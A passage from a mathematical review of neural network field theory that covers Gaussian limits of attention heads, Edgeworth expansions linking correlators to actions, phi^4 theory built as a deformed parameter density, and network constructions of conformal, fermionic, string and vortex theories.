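| Uncorrelated | 0 | 0.12 |
| Opposite | −1 | 1.88 |

If the tokens are identical, the attention weights don't affect the output, so it is exactly Gaussian. If the tokens are opposite, their values cancel when the weights are equal, and the size of the output depends heavily on the scores. When the scores are very large, the head copies one of the tokens, and for uncorrelated tokens of equal variance the output is Gaussian again, so larger scores don't necessarily make the output less Gaussian.

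Sakai and colleagues call the limiting distribution heavy-tailed, but its tails are heavier only than those of a Gaussian with the same average variance. It lacks the power-law tails of a Student's t-process because the attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so $V$ can never exceed the largest variance of any token. Very large outputs are therefore no more likely than for a Gaussian with that maximum variance.

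The simulations used four tokens and 50,000 draws for each distribution. With two heads, the output distribution moved steadily closer to the predicted one as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. At width 256, the prediction matched the simulations with both 1 and 256 heads. It also matched them for the narrower heads of real transformers, which divide the total width among the heads, although the theorem assumes full-width matrices.

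### The four-point function as a covariance

Ageev and Ageeva (2026), in *Neural Network Quantum Field Theory from Transformer Architectures*, turned a single head into a field. They represent a point $x$ by tokens, run the head and add up its $d_k$ output coordinates with independent random weights $z_i$:

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_k}z_i\,y_i(x).$$

The $z_i$ have mean zero and variance $1/d_k$, and their odd moments vanish. Averaging over them pairs up the coordinates, as the signs of the output weights did in the $\alpha$ example. The connected four-point function then splits into a part of order $1/d_k$, from terms with the same coordinate four times, and a part from pairs of different coordinates $i$ and $j$:

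$$\left(1-\frac1{d_k}\right)\Big(\mathbb{E}[y_i(x_1)y_i(x_2)y_j(x_3)y_j(x_4)] - \mathbb{E}[y_i(x_1)y_i(x_2)]\,\mathbb{E}[y_j(x_3)y_j(x_4)]\Big),$$

plus two similar terms for the other pairings. If the coordinates were independent, each bracket would be zero.

To evaluate the bracket, hold the query and key matrices fixed. The attention weights are then ordinary numbers, and coordinates $i$ and $j$ depend on separate columns of the value matrix, which are independent. The first average therefore factorises into $X_{12}X_{34}$, where $X_{12}$ is the two-point function of one coordinate for those query and key matrices:

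$$X_{12} = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{d}\sum_{u,v}A_u(x_1)\,A_v(x_2)\;t_u(x_1)\cdot t_v(x_2).$$

Here $t_u(x)$ are the tokens that the head attends to from $x$, $A_u(x)$ are the corresponding attention weights, $d$ is the number of components of a token, and $\sigma_V^2/d$ is the variance of the entries of the value matrix. Now average over the query and key matrices. At infinite width,

$$G_c^{(4)} = \mathrm{Cov}(X_{12},X_{34}) + \mathrm{Cov}(X_{13},X_{24}) + \mathrm{Cov}(X_{14},X_{23}).$$

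This form holds for any mixture of zero-mean Gaussian processes. A shared random scale is the special case $X_{12} = s^2\bar K_{12}$. If $x_3 = x_1$ and $x_4 = x_2$, the first covariance is the variance of $X_{12}$, which is positive unless $X_{12}$ is the same in every draw. When the scores are divided by the square root of the width, as is usual, they stay random, so the connected function generally doesn't vanish.

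The derivation holds for tokens that are not random. Ageev and Ageeva suggest in a footnote feeding the head the tokens of all the points in a correlator, but the output at $x_1$ would then depend on where the other points are, and the two- and four-point functions would not belong to the same random function. For the head to define a field, the tokens it attends to from $x$ must depend only on $x$ and the parameters. For translation invariance, they must also move with $x$, so a fixed list of context tokens would generally break the symmetry.

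To build physical theories, they propose tokens whose $d$ components are random cosines of $x$, as in cos-net. When attention doesn't mix tokens, the field is a weighted sum of only $d$ cosines, even if the head is infinitely wide. It is therefore a cos-net of width $d$, with an excess kurtosis of $1.5/d$ for cosines of equal amplitude. It also violates cluster decomposition, contrary to their conclusion for this case that the field satisfies the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms. To get the free scalar, $d$ would also have to go to infinity.

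### Many heads

A transformer layer normally has several heads with separate random matrices and combines their outputs. For fixed tokens, the heads are independent, so their cumulants add. With $N_h$ heads and output weights of variance $1/(N_hd_k)$, each head contributes a connected four-point function of order $1/N_h^2$, so the total is the single-head function divided by $N_h$. The layer becomes Gaussian as $N_h\to\infty$, just as a one-layer network does as its number of independent units grows.

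Real transformers have far fewer heads than coordinates. The original 2017 transformer had 8 heads of width 64, and GPT-3 had 96 heads of width 128. With 8 heads, the excess kurtosis in the two-token example is 0.015 for uncorrelated tokens and 0.24 for opposite ones. With 96 heads, it is at most 0.02, so in this example the Gaussian approximation is good at GPT-3's head count, at least for a single untrained layer. Sakai and colleagues object that the infinite-head limit differs significantly from real attention, which is true for some inputs when there are only a few heads.

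Hron and colleagues proved the many-head limit for deep networks with attention layers and found its kernel. If $K_{ij}(x,x')$ is the covariance between token $i$ of input $x$ and token $j$ of input $x'$, the layer turns it into

$$K'_{ab}(x,x') = \sum_{i,j}K_{ij}(x,x')\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_{ai}(x)A_{bj}(x')\right].$$

The randomness of the attention weights still affects this kernel through an average, although it no longer makes the output non-Gaussian. That average has no closed form for softmax, so Hron and colleagues replaced softmax with the identity function in their calculations. On a standard image-classification task, their best attention kernel reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the best earlier kernel of this type.

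Dividing the scores by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ also gives a Gaussian limit. Yang used this scaling to include attention in the general theorem of 2019. The scores then have a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt n$ and go to zero, so every token receives the same attention weight $1/s$ and the head computes a plain average. Starting with equal query and key matrices avoids this, because the scores then approach nonzero constants. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) also divides by $n$ to include attention among networks with a Gaussian limit.

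However, Hron and colleagues proved that constant attention weights can't reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer, which compares each pixel's neighbours in one image with the matching neighbours in another. Reproducing it requires the average of $A_{ai}A_{bj}$ to be nonzero only when $i$ and $j$ are matching neighbours of $a$ and $b$. With constant weights, this average is a product of two separate numbers, which can't follow that pattern, whereas random weights can be correlated so that it does.

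Later papers show that whether the limit is Gaussian depends on what grows and what one measures. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) studies four architectures that apply attention to graph nodes, and all four need infinitely many heads to reach a Gaussian process limit. *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) keeps the number of heads fixed and lets the number of tokens grow in proportion to the width. In that limit, the spectrum of the output matrix matches that of a Gaussian model. This result concerns only the spectrum of a large matrix, so it doesn't contradict the non-Gaussian correlators of a head with a fixed number of tokens.

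The argument that many heads make the field Gaussian also fails if the heads share anything random. In a transformer, all heads of a layer read the same tokens, and the cosine tokens of Ageev and Ageeva are random functions. As $N_h\to\infty$, the query and key matrices' contribution to the connected four-point function vanishes, but the covariance over the tokens remains. Without mixing between tokens, every head computes a weighted sum of the same $d$ cosines. With equal amplitudes and $d = 4$, the excess kurtosis at infinite head width is therefore 0.375 for any number of heads. Ageev and Ageeva's conclusion that the field becomes Gaussian holds only if the tokens are fixed or each head draws its own.

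## 2023: from correlators to an action, and from an action to a network

Until 2023, the action of a non-Gaussian network ensemble mostly had to be guessed. In 2020, Halverson, Maiti and Stoner assumed a local $\phi^4$ term and fitted its coefficient to measured correlators. In 2023, Demirtas and colleagues showed how to compute the action from known correlators, and how to find a parameter density that produces a chosen action. They used the second method to write $\phi^4$ theory, the standard first example of an interacting field theory, as a network.

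### From cumulants to a density

Take a single output $\phi$ with mean zero. Its characteristic function is $\mathbb{E}[e^{iJ\phi}] = e^{W(iJ)}$, and an inverse Fourier transform recovers the density:

$$P(\phi) = \int\frac{dJ}{2\pi}\,e^{-iJ\phi}\exp\left(\sum_{r\ge2}\frac{\kappa_r}{r!}(iJ)^r\right).$$

The $r=2$ term alone gives a Gaussian. Differentiating $e^{-iJ\phi}$ with respect to $\phi$ multiplies it by $-iJ$, so we can replace every other factor of $iJ$ with $-d/d\phi$ and move it outside the integral:

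$$P(\phi) = \exp\left(\sum_{r\ge3}\frac{\kappa_r}{r!}\left(-\frac{d}{d\phi}\right)^r\right)\frac{e^{-\phi^2/2\kappa_2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\kappa_2}}.$$

This is the Edgeworth expansion, which statisticians use to correct the central limit theorem. If $\kappa_4$ is small and the higher cumulants are smaller still, we need only the fourth derivative, which gives Antognini's 2019 correction for any variance:

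$$P(\phi) \approx \frac{e^{-\phi^2/2\kappa_2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\kappa_2}}\left[1 + \frac{\kappa_4}{24}\left(\frac{\phi^4}{\kappa_2^4} - \frac{6\phi^2}{\kappa_2^3} + \frac{3}{\kappa_2^2}\right)\right].$$

The action is minus the logarithm of the density. Since $\log(1+u)\approx u$, up to a constant it is

$$S(\phi) \approx \left(\frac{1}{2\kappa_2} + \frac{\kappa_4}{4\kappa_2^3}\right)\phi^2 - \frac{\kappa_4}{24\kappa_2^4}\,\phi^4.$$

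So the quartic coupling is $-\kappa_4/(24\kappa_2^4)$, and its sign is opposite to that of the fourth cumulant.

Demirtas and colleagues try this on a sum of $N$ independent numbers, each uniform between −½ and ½, divided by $\sqrt N$. The variance is $1/12$ and the fourth cumulant is $-1/(120N)$, so the action is

$$S(\phi) \approx 6\phi^2 + \frac{18}{5N}\left(2\phi^4-\phi^2\right).$$

They give the error as order $N^{-3/2}$, but it is actually of order $1/N^2$ because the odd cumulants vanish. At $N=4$, the exact density at zero is 1.333, compared with 1.382 for the Gaussian approximation and 1.329 for the quartic one. The approximation is poorer at the ends of the range. The sum can't exceed $\sqrt N/2$ in absolute value, so the true action is infinite beyond that bound, which no polynomial can reproduce.

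Here every cumulant has a simple closed form, but the density is an infinite series. Physicists usually have a short formula for the action and a series for the correlators.

### When the truncated action has no lower bound

A ReLU network with Gaussian output weights, scaled to unit variance, has $\kappa_4 = 15/N$. Its truncated action is

$$S(\phi) \approx \left(\frac12+\frac{15}{4N}\right)\phi^2 - \frac{5}{8N}\,\phi^4.$$

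This rises until $\phi^2 = 0.4N+3$ and then falls without limit, so $e^{-S}$ is not a probability density. The turning point is at 6.6 standard deviations for a width of 100 and 3.3 for a width of 20. The real network's action has no such turning point. The network's output has exponential tails, so the action eventually grows in proportion to $|\phi|$.

As with the action fitted in 2020, the quartic term can be used only as a small perturbation. Expanding $e^{-S}$ in this term gives the square bracket above again. For an excess kurtosis between 0 and 4, the bracket is nowhere negative, and the density has exactly the right variance and fourth cumulant. With a negative fourth cumulant, by contrast, the truncated action is bounded below, but the bracket turns negative at large $\phi$.

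### Feynman diagrams in reverse

For a whole field, the same steps give

$$e^{-S[\phi]} \propto \exp\left(\sum_{r\ge3}\frac{(-1)^r}{r!}\int d^dx_1\cdots d^dx_r\,G_c^{(r)}(x_1,\dots,x_r)\,\frac{\delta}{\delta\phi(x_1)}\cdots\frac{\delta}{\delta\phi(x_r)}\right)e^{-S_G[\phi]},$$

where $S_G$ is the quadratic action built from the exact kernel. Ordinary perturbation theory has a formula of the same shape, in which derivatives with respect to the source $J$ act on a Gaussian in $J$ and the couplings are the coefficients. Demirtas and colleagues point out that one can therefore use Feynman diagrams in the opposite direction:

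| | Usual direction | Edgeworth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vertices | couplings | connected correlators |
| Lines | kernel | inverse kernel |
| Sum of connected diagrams | connected correlators | couplings |

To find the term in the action with $r$ fields, draw every connected diagram with $r$ free ends and attach a field $\phi$ to each end. A vertex with $n$ lines contributes $(-1)^nG_c^{(n)}$, and every line contributes $-K^{-1}$. Integrate over all the points, divide by the number of ways to rearrange the diagram without changing it, and reverse the overall sign because $S = -\log P$. (The paper's rules omit the minus sign on the lines. This doesn't affect the leading quartic term, but it reverses any diagram with an odd number of internal lines, such as the correction to the $\phi^2$ term.)

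The simplest diagram is a single four-point vertex with four free ends, and there are 24 ways to rearrange it:

$$S_4[\phi] = -\frac{1}{24}\int d^dy_1\cdots d^dy_4\;G_c^{(4)}(y_1,\dots,y_4)\,\psi(y_1)\cdots\psi(y_4), \qquad \psi(y) = \int d^dx\,K^{-1}(y,x)\,\phi(x).$$

For one hidden layer of independent units, a vertex with $n$ lines is of order $N^{1-n/2}$, so this is the only quartic term of order $1/N$. Terms with six fields begin at order $1/N^2$. They come from a six-point vertex and from two four-point vertices joined by a line. At a single input with unit variance, these diagrams give

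$$\left(\frac{\kappa_4^2}{72}-\frac{\kappa_6}{720}\right)\phi^6.$$

For the ReLU network, $\kappa_6 = 660/N^2$ and the coefficient is $+2.2/N^2$. So the action is bounded below again at the next order, and it was unbounded at order $1/N$ only because the expansion was truncated there.

As a consistency check, Demirtas and colleagues start from an action with the quartic term $\frac{1}{4!}\int\lambda(x_1,\dots,x_4)\,\phi(x_1)\cdots\phi(x_4)$, compute the correlators to first order, and use the Edgeworth expansion to recover the action. The connected four-point function is

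$$G_c^{(4)}(x_1,\dots,x_4) = -\int d^dy_1\cdots d^dy_4\,\lambda(y_1,\dots,y_4)\,K(x_1,y_1)\cdots K(x_4,y_4),$$

and its minus sign cancels the one in $S_4$. The paper prints this correlator with a plus sign, which would reverse the sign of the recovered interaction, though its final action is correct.

### Why the interaction in cos-net is not local

The diagram rules give the leading interaction of the cosine network exactly. Take one input dimension and Gaussian output weights with $\mathbb{E}[a^2] = \sigma_a^2$. Each exponential in the network's four-point function is an average over the frequency $b$, for instance

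$$E_{12|34} = \mathbb{E}_b\left[e^{ib(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)}\right].$$

Integrating it against four factors of $\psi$ gives $\mathbb{E}_b[|\tilde\psi(b)|^4]$, and $\tilde\psi = \tilde\phi/\tilde K$. The subtracted products of kernels give the square of $\int\phi K^{-1}\phi = 2S_G$. Altogether,

$$S_4[\phi] = -\frac{3\sigma_a^4}{64N}\,\mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{|\tilde\phi(b)|^4}{\tilde K(b)^4}\right] + \frac{S_G[\phi]^2}{2N}.$$

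Both terms are nonlocal, meaning that neither is a single integral over $x$ of the field and its derivatives at $x$. The average over $b$ couples each wave only to itself, because a cosine unit has a single frequency, whereas a local $\phi^4$ term couples any four waves whose momenta add up to zero. $S_G^2$ is a product of two integrals over all of space.

In *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons*, Sen and Vaidya (2025) find the same pattern in the free scalar network at finite width. Its connected four-point function vanishes except at special combinations of momenta. They conclude that finite width can't supply the local interactions that physical theories typically have.

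Demirtas and colleagues also describe the interaction as non-local, but their explicit formula is wrong. In one dimension, the inverse kernel contains $e^{-\nabla^2/2\sigma_b^2}$, but the printed exponent multiplies by $\sigma_b^2$ instead of dividing by it. Since $\sigma_b$ is an inverse length, only division makes the exponent dimensionless. The error carries over into the printed quartic term. Demirtas and colleagues call the quadratic part of the action local because it acts at one point, even though it contains derivatives of every order.

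At finite width, even the exact series can't define a density on whole functions. A one-dimensional cosine network has $3N$ parameters, so its outputs at more than $3N$ inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension and have no joint density. The expansion in $1/N$ makes sense for a fixed number of inputs as the width grows.

### Why dependence alone needs infinitely many terms

If the interactions come only from dependence between units, the ordering by powers of $1/N$ disappears. At infinite width, every connected correlator beyond two points is proportional to the strength $\alpha$ of the dependence. To first order in $\alpha$, the quartic coupling then gets an infinite series of contributions, from the four-point vertex, the six-point vertex with one closed loop, the eight-point vertex with two loops, and so on. The action also contains every even power of $\phi$ at this order. Demirtas and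 colleagues conclude that no finite truncation is adequate unless the theory has further structure.

Their example of coupled hidden units shows how badly a truncation can fail. With probability $\alpha$, all the hidden units share a standard Gaussian variable $H$, and at infinite width the output has variance $1+H^2$ instead of 1. Comparing the two densities gives the coefficient of $\phi^4$ in the action to first order in $\alpha$:

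$$-\frac{\alpha}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{H^4}{(1+H^2)^{5/2}}\right] \approx -0.014\,\alpha.$$

Expanding the denominator in powers of $H^2$ reproduces the diagrams one by one. They contribute $-0.375\alpha$, $+4.7\alpha$, $-57\alpha$ and $+775\alpha$. The first is 27 times too large, and each later one is more than ten times the size of the one before. The series diverges, so adding diagrams makes the answer worse, even though the coefficient is small and well defined.

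### From a chosen action to a parameter density

Going from an action to a network takes much less work. Start from a network whose infinite-width limit is Gaussian with action $S_G$ and parameter density $P_G(\theta)$. Then insert a factor $e^{-V[\phi]}$ into the average that defines the partition function:

$$Z[J] \propto \int d\theta\,P_G(\theta)\,e^{-V[\phi_\theta]}\,e^{\int d^dx\,J(x)\phi_\theta(x)}.$$

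In function space, this factor adds $V$ to the action. In parameter space, it multiplies the density. Both describe the same average, so the theory with action $S_G+V$ is the original architecture with the new density

$$P(\theta) \propto P_G(\theta)\,e^{-V[\phi_\theta]}.$$

The method also works for quadratic terms. The term $V = \frac{\delta}{2}\int\phi^2$ changes the squared mass of a free scalar from $m^2$ to $m^2+\delta$, though it is easier to write the new mass into the architecture. *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* compares these two approaches for a pair of scalar fields with unequal masses. They give different expressions for how the parameters break the symmetry between the fields, but the expressions agree inside every correlator.

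For $\phi^4$ theory, Demirtas and colleagues begin with the free scalar network of 2021. Write $\phi_{a,b,c}$ for its output, with Gaussian output weights $a$, frequencies $b$ and phases $c$. They choose $V = \frac{\lambda}{4!}\int d^dx\,\phi^4$ with $\lambda>0$ and substitute the network for $\phi$, so that the exponent depends only on the parameters:

$$P(a,b,c) \propto P_G(a)\,P_G(b)\,P_G(c)\,\exp\left[-\frac{\lambda}{4!}\int d^dx\;\phi_{a,b,c}(x)^4\right].$$

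As $N\to\infty$, this gives the action

$$S[\phi] = \int d^dx\left[\frac12\,\phi\left(-\nabla^2+m^2\right)\phi+\frac{\lambda}{4!}\,\phi^4\right],$$

restricted to waves with momentum below the cutoff $\Lambda$. The interaction is local because we put in a local one. If we lower $\Lambda$ and keep the correlators fixed, $\lambda$ changes as it would in any $\phi^4$ theory, and in the network this is a change in the parameter density.

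The formula is not well defined as written. Cosines don't decay, so the integral of $\phi^4$ over all space is infinite, and *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the construction technically needs a finite volume. In two or more dimensions, removing the cutoff also makes the variance $C$ of the field at a point infinite, as in the free theory. The usual remedy in two dimensions is Wick ordering, which replaces $\phi^4$ with $\phi^4-6C\phi^2+3C^2$. *Constructive Neural Network Field Theory* proves that a network version of the result converges. Sen and Vaidya point out that in four dimensions no interaction remains once the cutoff is removed.

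A local action can violate the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, although Demirtas and colleagues write that local actions automatically satisfy them. For example, $\frac12\int\phi\,(-\nabla^2+m^2)^2\phi$ is local, and in one dimension its kernel is proportional to $(1+m|t|)\,e^{-m|t|}$. The logarithm of this kernel curves downwards, so the theory fails the two-point test for reflection positivity. The $\phi^4$ action avoids this problem because its only derivatives are squared first derivatives, but its momentum cutoff still violates reflection positivity, as it does for the free field.

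### What the new density does to the weights

The interaction is local in $x$, but not in the network. Ageev, Ageeva and Bernakevich (2026), in *Neural Network Field Theory and the AdS/CFT Correspondence*, write it out for a field $\phi = N^{-1/2}\sum_i a_if_i$, where $f_i$ is the function computed by hidden unit $i$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{4!}\int\phi^4 = \frac{\lambda}{4!\,N^2}\sum_{i,j,k,l}V_{ijkl}\,a_ia_ja_ka_l, \qquad V_{ijkl} = \int f_if_jf_kf_l.$$

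The units in their model extend over the whole space, so in general every group of four units overlaps and all the output weights affect one another. At width 100, the sum has about 4.4 million distinct coefficients.

The single-input case shows what kind of dependence this is. Let $\phi = N^{-1/2}\sum_i a_i$, and suppose we multiply the Gaussian density of the weights by $e^{-\lambda\phi^4/24}$. This changes the distribution along only one direction in weight space, so $\phi$ has a density proportional to $e^{-\phi^2/2-\lambda\phi^4/24}$ at every width. With $\lambda=1$, the variance of $\phi$ falls from 1 to 0.75, which requires a covariance of only $-0.25/N$ between any two weights. Any fixed group of weights becomes independent as $N$ grows, but the roughly $N^2$ covariances together still change the distribution of $\phi$. If the weights instead share a random scale, the dependence between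 any two of them is the same at every $N$.

### The sign of the fourth cumulant

These two kinds of dependence also change the fourth cumulant in opposite directions. A shared random scale can't make it negative. In $\phi^4$ theory, its leading term at a single point $x$ is $-\lambda\int d^dy\,K(x,y)^4$, which is negative whenever $\lambda$ is positive because the quartic term suppresses large values of the field. In the single-input example, the exact fourth cumulant is $-0.074$ at $\lambda = 0.1$, where the leading formula gives $-0.1$. At $\lambda = 1$, the exact value is $-0.19$ and the leading formula gives $-1$, which is far off but has the right sign.

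So no random scale shared by all units can reproduce $\phi^4$ theory with a positive $\lambda$. A negative $\lambda$ would give the sign that a random scale produces, but then $e^{-S}$ would not be a probability density.

Ageev and colleagues apply the same test to finite width. For a network with Gaussian output weights and random hidden units, they show that the fourth cumulant of any weighted average of the field over space is $3/N$ times a variance, so it can't be negative. The leading effect of a local $\phi^4$ interaction is negative. The sign can therefore rule out such an interaction, but a negative sign isn't enough to confirm one, because cosine units of constant amplitude have a negative fourth cumulant at a single input even though their interactions are not local.

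At finite width, a deformed network contains both effects. Multiplying the parameter density by $e^{-V}$ adds $V$ to whatever action the finite network already has. With a single input, unit variance and an excess kurtosis of $\gamma/N$ before the deformation, the quartic coefficient becomes

$$\frac{1}{24}\left(\lambda-\frac{\gamma}{N}\right)$$

to leading order. For cosine units with Gaussian output weights, $\gamma=1.5$. At $\lambda=0.1$ the two contributions cancel at a width of 15, and a narrower network would have heavy tails despite its $\phi^4$ term.

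### Does $\phi^4$ theory need infinite width?

Demirtas and colleagues argue that it does, using universal approximation theorems, by which wide enough networks can approximate any reasonable function. They reason that functions with finite action are fairly general and occur with nonzero probability. A network of fixed width can only approximate some of these functions, so it probably cannot represent at least one function in the theory exactly. The ability to approximate functions, which is useful in machine learning, would then be a defect here.

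The conclusion is right for the theory without a cutoff, but the argument for it is not quite right. Even for the free field in one dimension, functions with finite action have total probability zero, because typical draws are too jagged to have a derivative. *Constructive Neural Network Field Theory* gives a firmer reason. Finitely many parameters define a measure on a finite-dimensional space of ordinary functions, while in two or more dimensions the fields of the theory are not functions, so the theory can appear only in a limit.

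A network of finite width can represent $\phi^4$ theory exactly if the theory has a cutoff and a finite volume. On a circle of circumference 10 with a cutoff of 10, the field has only 31 independent waves: a constant, 15 cosines and 15 sines. A network with one unit for each wave, fixed frequencies and Gaussian output weights of the right variances is exactly Gaussian, and multiplying its density by $e^{-V}$ gives the regulated $\phi^4$ theory exactly. Ageev and colleagues also note that fixed units, unlike random ones, can reproduce a regulated kernel exactly. *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* lists as an open question whether finite width fundamentally rules out a local action. This example suggests that, for the interaction term, the obstacle is the random choice of frequencies, at least while the cutoff remains.

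### The difficulty of drawing samples

The parameter description was attractive mainly because anyone can draw a network by initialising it. This no longer works with the new density, because its parameters are not independent. Demirtas and colleagues hope that an easily sampled $\phi^4$ network could let physicists avoid Monte Carlo simulation entirely, but say it isn't clear that theirs is easy to sample.

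Drawing free networks and giving each the weight $e^{-V}$ works only in small volumes, because the weights become more uneven as the volume grows. Suppose the field consists of $n$ independent regions, each like the single-input example with $\lambda=1$. Then 100,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about 3,900 unweighted ones for $n=100$, and to less than one for $n=1{,}000$.

The alternative is a Markov chain, which changes the parameters step by step, much as lattice simulations change the field. Ageev and colleagues make the problem somewhat easier by drawing the frequencies and phases from their original densities, holding them fixed, and deforming only the density of the output weights. For fixed hidden units, $\phi$ is linear in the weights, so the exponent $\frac12\sum_ia_i^2+\frac{\lambda}{4!}\int\phi^4$ is convex and the density has a single peak, with no others where a chain could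 get stuck. Wick ordering subtracts a multiple of $\phi^2$, which can make the exponent non-convex. At finite width their ensemble also differs from that of Demirtas and colleagues, whose density gives more weight to frequencies and phases that keep $\int\phi^4$ small.

Ageev and colleagues call the density deformation "circular", because one has to prescribe the interaction before constructing the network. They propose getting it from simpler parts. At each point, add $M$ binary units $s_k=\pm1$, each with a factor $e^{g\phi s_k}$. Summing over their values gives $(2\cosh g\phi)^M$, and

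$$\log\cosh(g\phi) = \frac{g^2\phi^2}{2}-\frac{g^4\phi^4}{12}+\cdots$$

An extra factor $e^{-Mg^2\phi^2/2}$ cancels the quadratic part. Setting $g^4 = \lambda/(2M)$ leaves $e^{-\lambda\phi^4/24}$, with corrections that shrink as $1/\sqrt M$. The interaction is local because each binary unit couples to the field at only one point, so locality is still imposed by design.

This version also helps explain the negative cumulant. For given binary values, $\phi$ is Gaussian with a fixed variance and a mean that depends on those values. Mixing Gaussians of different variances always produces heavy tails, but mixing Gaussians with different means can produce light ones. Sampling also becomes simple in principle, because one can alternate between drawing the binary values given the field and drawing the field given the binary values. But a larger $M$ ties the field more closely to the current binary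 values, so the chain moves more slowly as the approximation improves.

Demirtas and colleagues also describe an interacting ensemble that needs no Markov chain. Draw independent noise at every point $a$ of a line, with cumulants $\kappa_n$, and smear it with a bump $f(x-a) = e^{-(x-a)^2/\beta}$. The connected correlators are

$$G_c^{(n)}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \kappa_n\int da\,\prod_{i=1}^nf(x_i-a).$$

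Cluster decomposition holds because each bump is localized. With $\beta=1$, the kernel has the same shape as that of a cosine network with $\sigma_b=1$, but the connected four-point functions differ at large distances. For points at 0, 10, 20 and 30, the bump network's is proportional to $e^{-500}$, while the cosine network's is $0.375/N$ for Gaussian output weights with unit variance.

But like the cosine network, this ensemble fails reflection positivity whether or not the noise is Gaussian, since the test on two points involves only the kernel. It also can't imitate $\phi^4$ theory, because once again the fourth cumulant can't be negative. Noise that is independent from point to point, however finely one divides the line, must be a combination of Gaussian noise and random jumps, and the jumps can only add to the fourth cumulant.

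## 2024 to early 2026: which field theories can be written as networks

The 2023 method turns a scalar theory with a known action into a parameter density. But some fields don't take ordinary numbers as values, and some theories have no known action. From 2024, researchers designed networks for such theories one at a time. Two later papers addressed whether every theory has a network description.

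### The theories built so far

A conformal field theory is unchanged by transformations that preserve angles, including changes of scale. Its two-point function must be proportional to $|x-y|^{-2\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the field's scaling dimension. Halverson, Naskar and Tian (2024), in *Conformal Fields from Neural Networks*, use Dirac's idea that conformal transformations of $D$-dimensional space are Lorentz transformations, the symmetries of special relativity, in a space with two more dimensions. They define a network $\Phi(X)$ on the larger space, with a Lorentz-invariant parameter density and an architecture that satisfies $\Phi(\lambda X) = \lambda^{-\Delta}\Phi(X)$. Each ordinary point $x$ corresponds to a point $X$ with $X\cdot X = 0$, and any two such points satisfy $X\cdot Y = -\frac12|x-y|^2$. Lorentz invariance makes the two-point function depend only on $X\cdot Y$, and the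 scaling rule makes it proportional to $(X\cdot Y)^{-\Delta}$, and therefore to $|x-y|^{-2\Delta}$.

This construction uses "random network" in a looser sense than usual. No probability density for a nonzero vector is unchanged by every Lorentz transformation, so Halverson and colleagues allow "densities" that are not probabilities, and define some averages by analytic continuation. *Notes on algebraic perspective on neural network conformal theories* (2026) discusses a four-dimensional example with $\Delta = -1$. Its two-point function is proportional to $|x-y|^2$, which is zero when the points coincide. A real random number with zero variance is constant, so drawing real-valued networks could not produce these correlators. The same paper finds infinitely many different network fields at any given $\Delta$. It is also unclear how to impose reflection positivity on the general construction.

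*Conformal Defects in Neural Network Field Theories* (2025) uses the same larger space to add defects, such as lines or surfaces that break part of the symmetry. *Spinning Conformal Correlators from Neural Networks* extends the method to fields with spin. In two dimensions, conformal symmetry can extend to the infinite-dimensional Virasoro symmetry, but this requires a local energy-momentum tensor, which the massless free field has and most generalised free theories lack. Halverson's 2026 lectures also list a network with Virasoro symmetry.

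Fermions, such as electrons, need fields that anticommute, so that $\psi(x)\psi(y) = -\psi(y)\psi(x)$. In *Fermions and Supersymmetry in Neural Network Field Theories*, Frank, Halverson and colleagues (2025) construct such fields by making the output weights Grassmann numbers, symbols that obey $ab = -ba$. Grassmann numbers can't be drawn at random, so averages over them are defined by algebraic rules. The cumulant argument for wide networks still works, so at infinite width the network can be the free Dirac field. Finite width adds an interaction between four fermions. Making the output weights of a fermion network dependent on those of a scalar network gives a Yukawa coupling, the type of interaction through which the Higgs field gives electrons their mass. For supersymmetry, which relates fermions to bosons, the network's input also has Grassmann coordinates.

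The bosonic string needs both kinds of network. A moving string sweeps out a two-dimensional surface, and its position in a $D$-dimensional spacetime gives $D$ fields on that surface. In the construction that Halverson describes, each field is a cosine network with spectrum proportional to $1/p^2$ between a lower cutoff $\epsilon$ and an upper cutoff $\Lambda$. Grassmann networks supply the ghost fields that the theory also requires. The variance $\sigma_a^2$ of the output weights fixes the string's only physical parameter,

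$$\alpha' = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\Lambda^2-\epsilon^2}.$$

At infinite width, averaging over the parameters analytically reproduces the Virasoro–Shapiro formula for the scattering of four closed strings. The fields on the surface are free, so the network can be Gaussian. A regularised count of the network's parameters also gives an anomaly proportional to $D-26$, which recovers the 26 dimensions that the bosonic string is known to need.

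A sum of cosines can't represent vortices in a field of angles. The sum returns to its starting value around any closed loop, whereas an angle can increase by $2\pi$ around a loop that encloses a vortex. In their paper on topological effects, Ferko and colleagues add discrete parameters that specify the vortices, and average over these as well as the continuous parameters. The network then shows the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which pairs of opposite vortices separate above a critical temperature. Without vortices, correlations fall as a power of distance at every temperature and there is no transition. Discrete parameters also let a string wind around a circular dimension. The network then has the expected symmetry between circles of radius $R$ and $\alpha'/R$, which exchanges winding with momentum.

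In all these examples, the designers knew the target and built in its distinctive feature. The vortices, for instance, follow the probability density that physicists already use for them. Ferko and colleagues state that they don't expect an unconstrained network to discover topology. In November 2026, Ageev and colleagues added interacting fields in the curved space of the AdS/CFT correspondence, and they too took the interaction from a prescribed field theory.

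### Quantum paths as sums with random coefficients

In one dimension, a Euclidean field is a random path $x(t)$, such as the position of a quantum particle in imaginary time. *Neural network representation of quantum systems* (2024) writes such paths as ReLU networks and converts the probability factor $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the action, into a density on the networks' parameters. In *Quantum Mechanics and Neural Networks*, Ferko and Halverson (2025) require only that the two-point function be finite and continuous, so they do not need an action. They represent the path with the Kosambi–Karhunen–Loève expansion, a result from the 1940s.

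Take a path on an interval $[a,b]$, subtract its mean, and let $K(t,s)$ be its two-point function. The first step is to diagonalise $K$ as if it were a matrix, by finding functions $f_k$ and numbers $\lambda_k$ with

$$\int_a^b K(t,s)\,f_k(s)\,ds = \lambda_k f_k(t).$$

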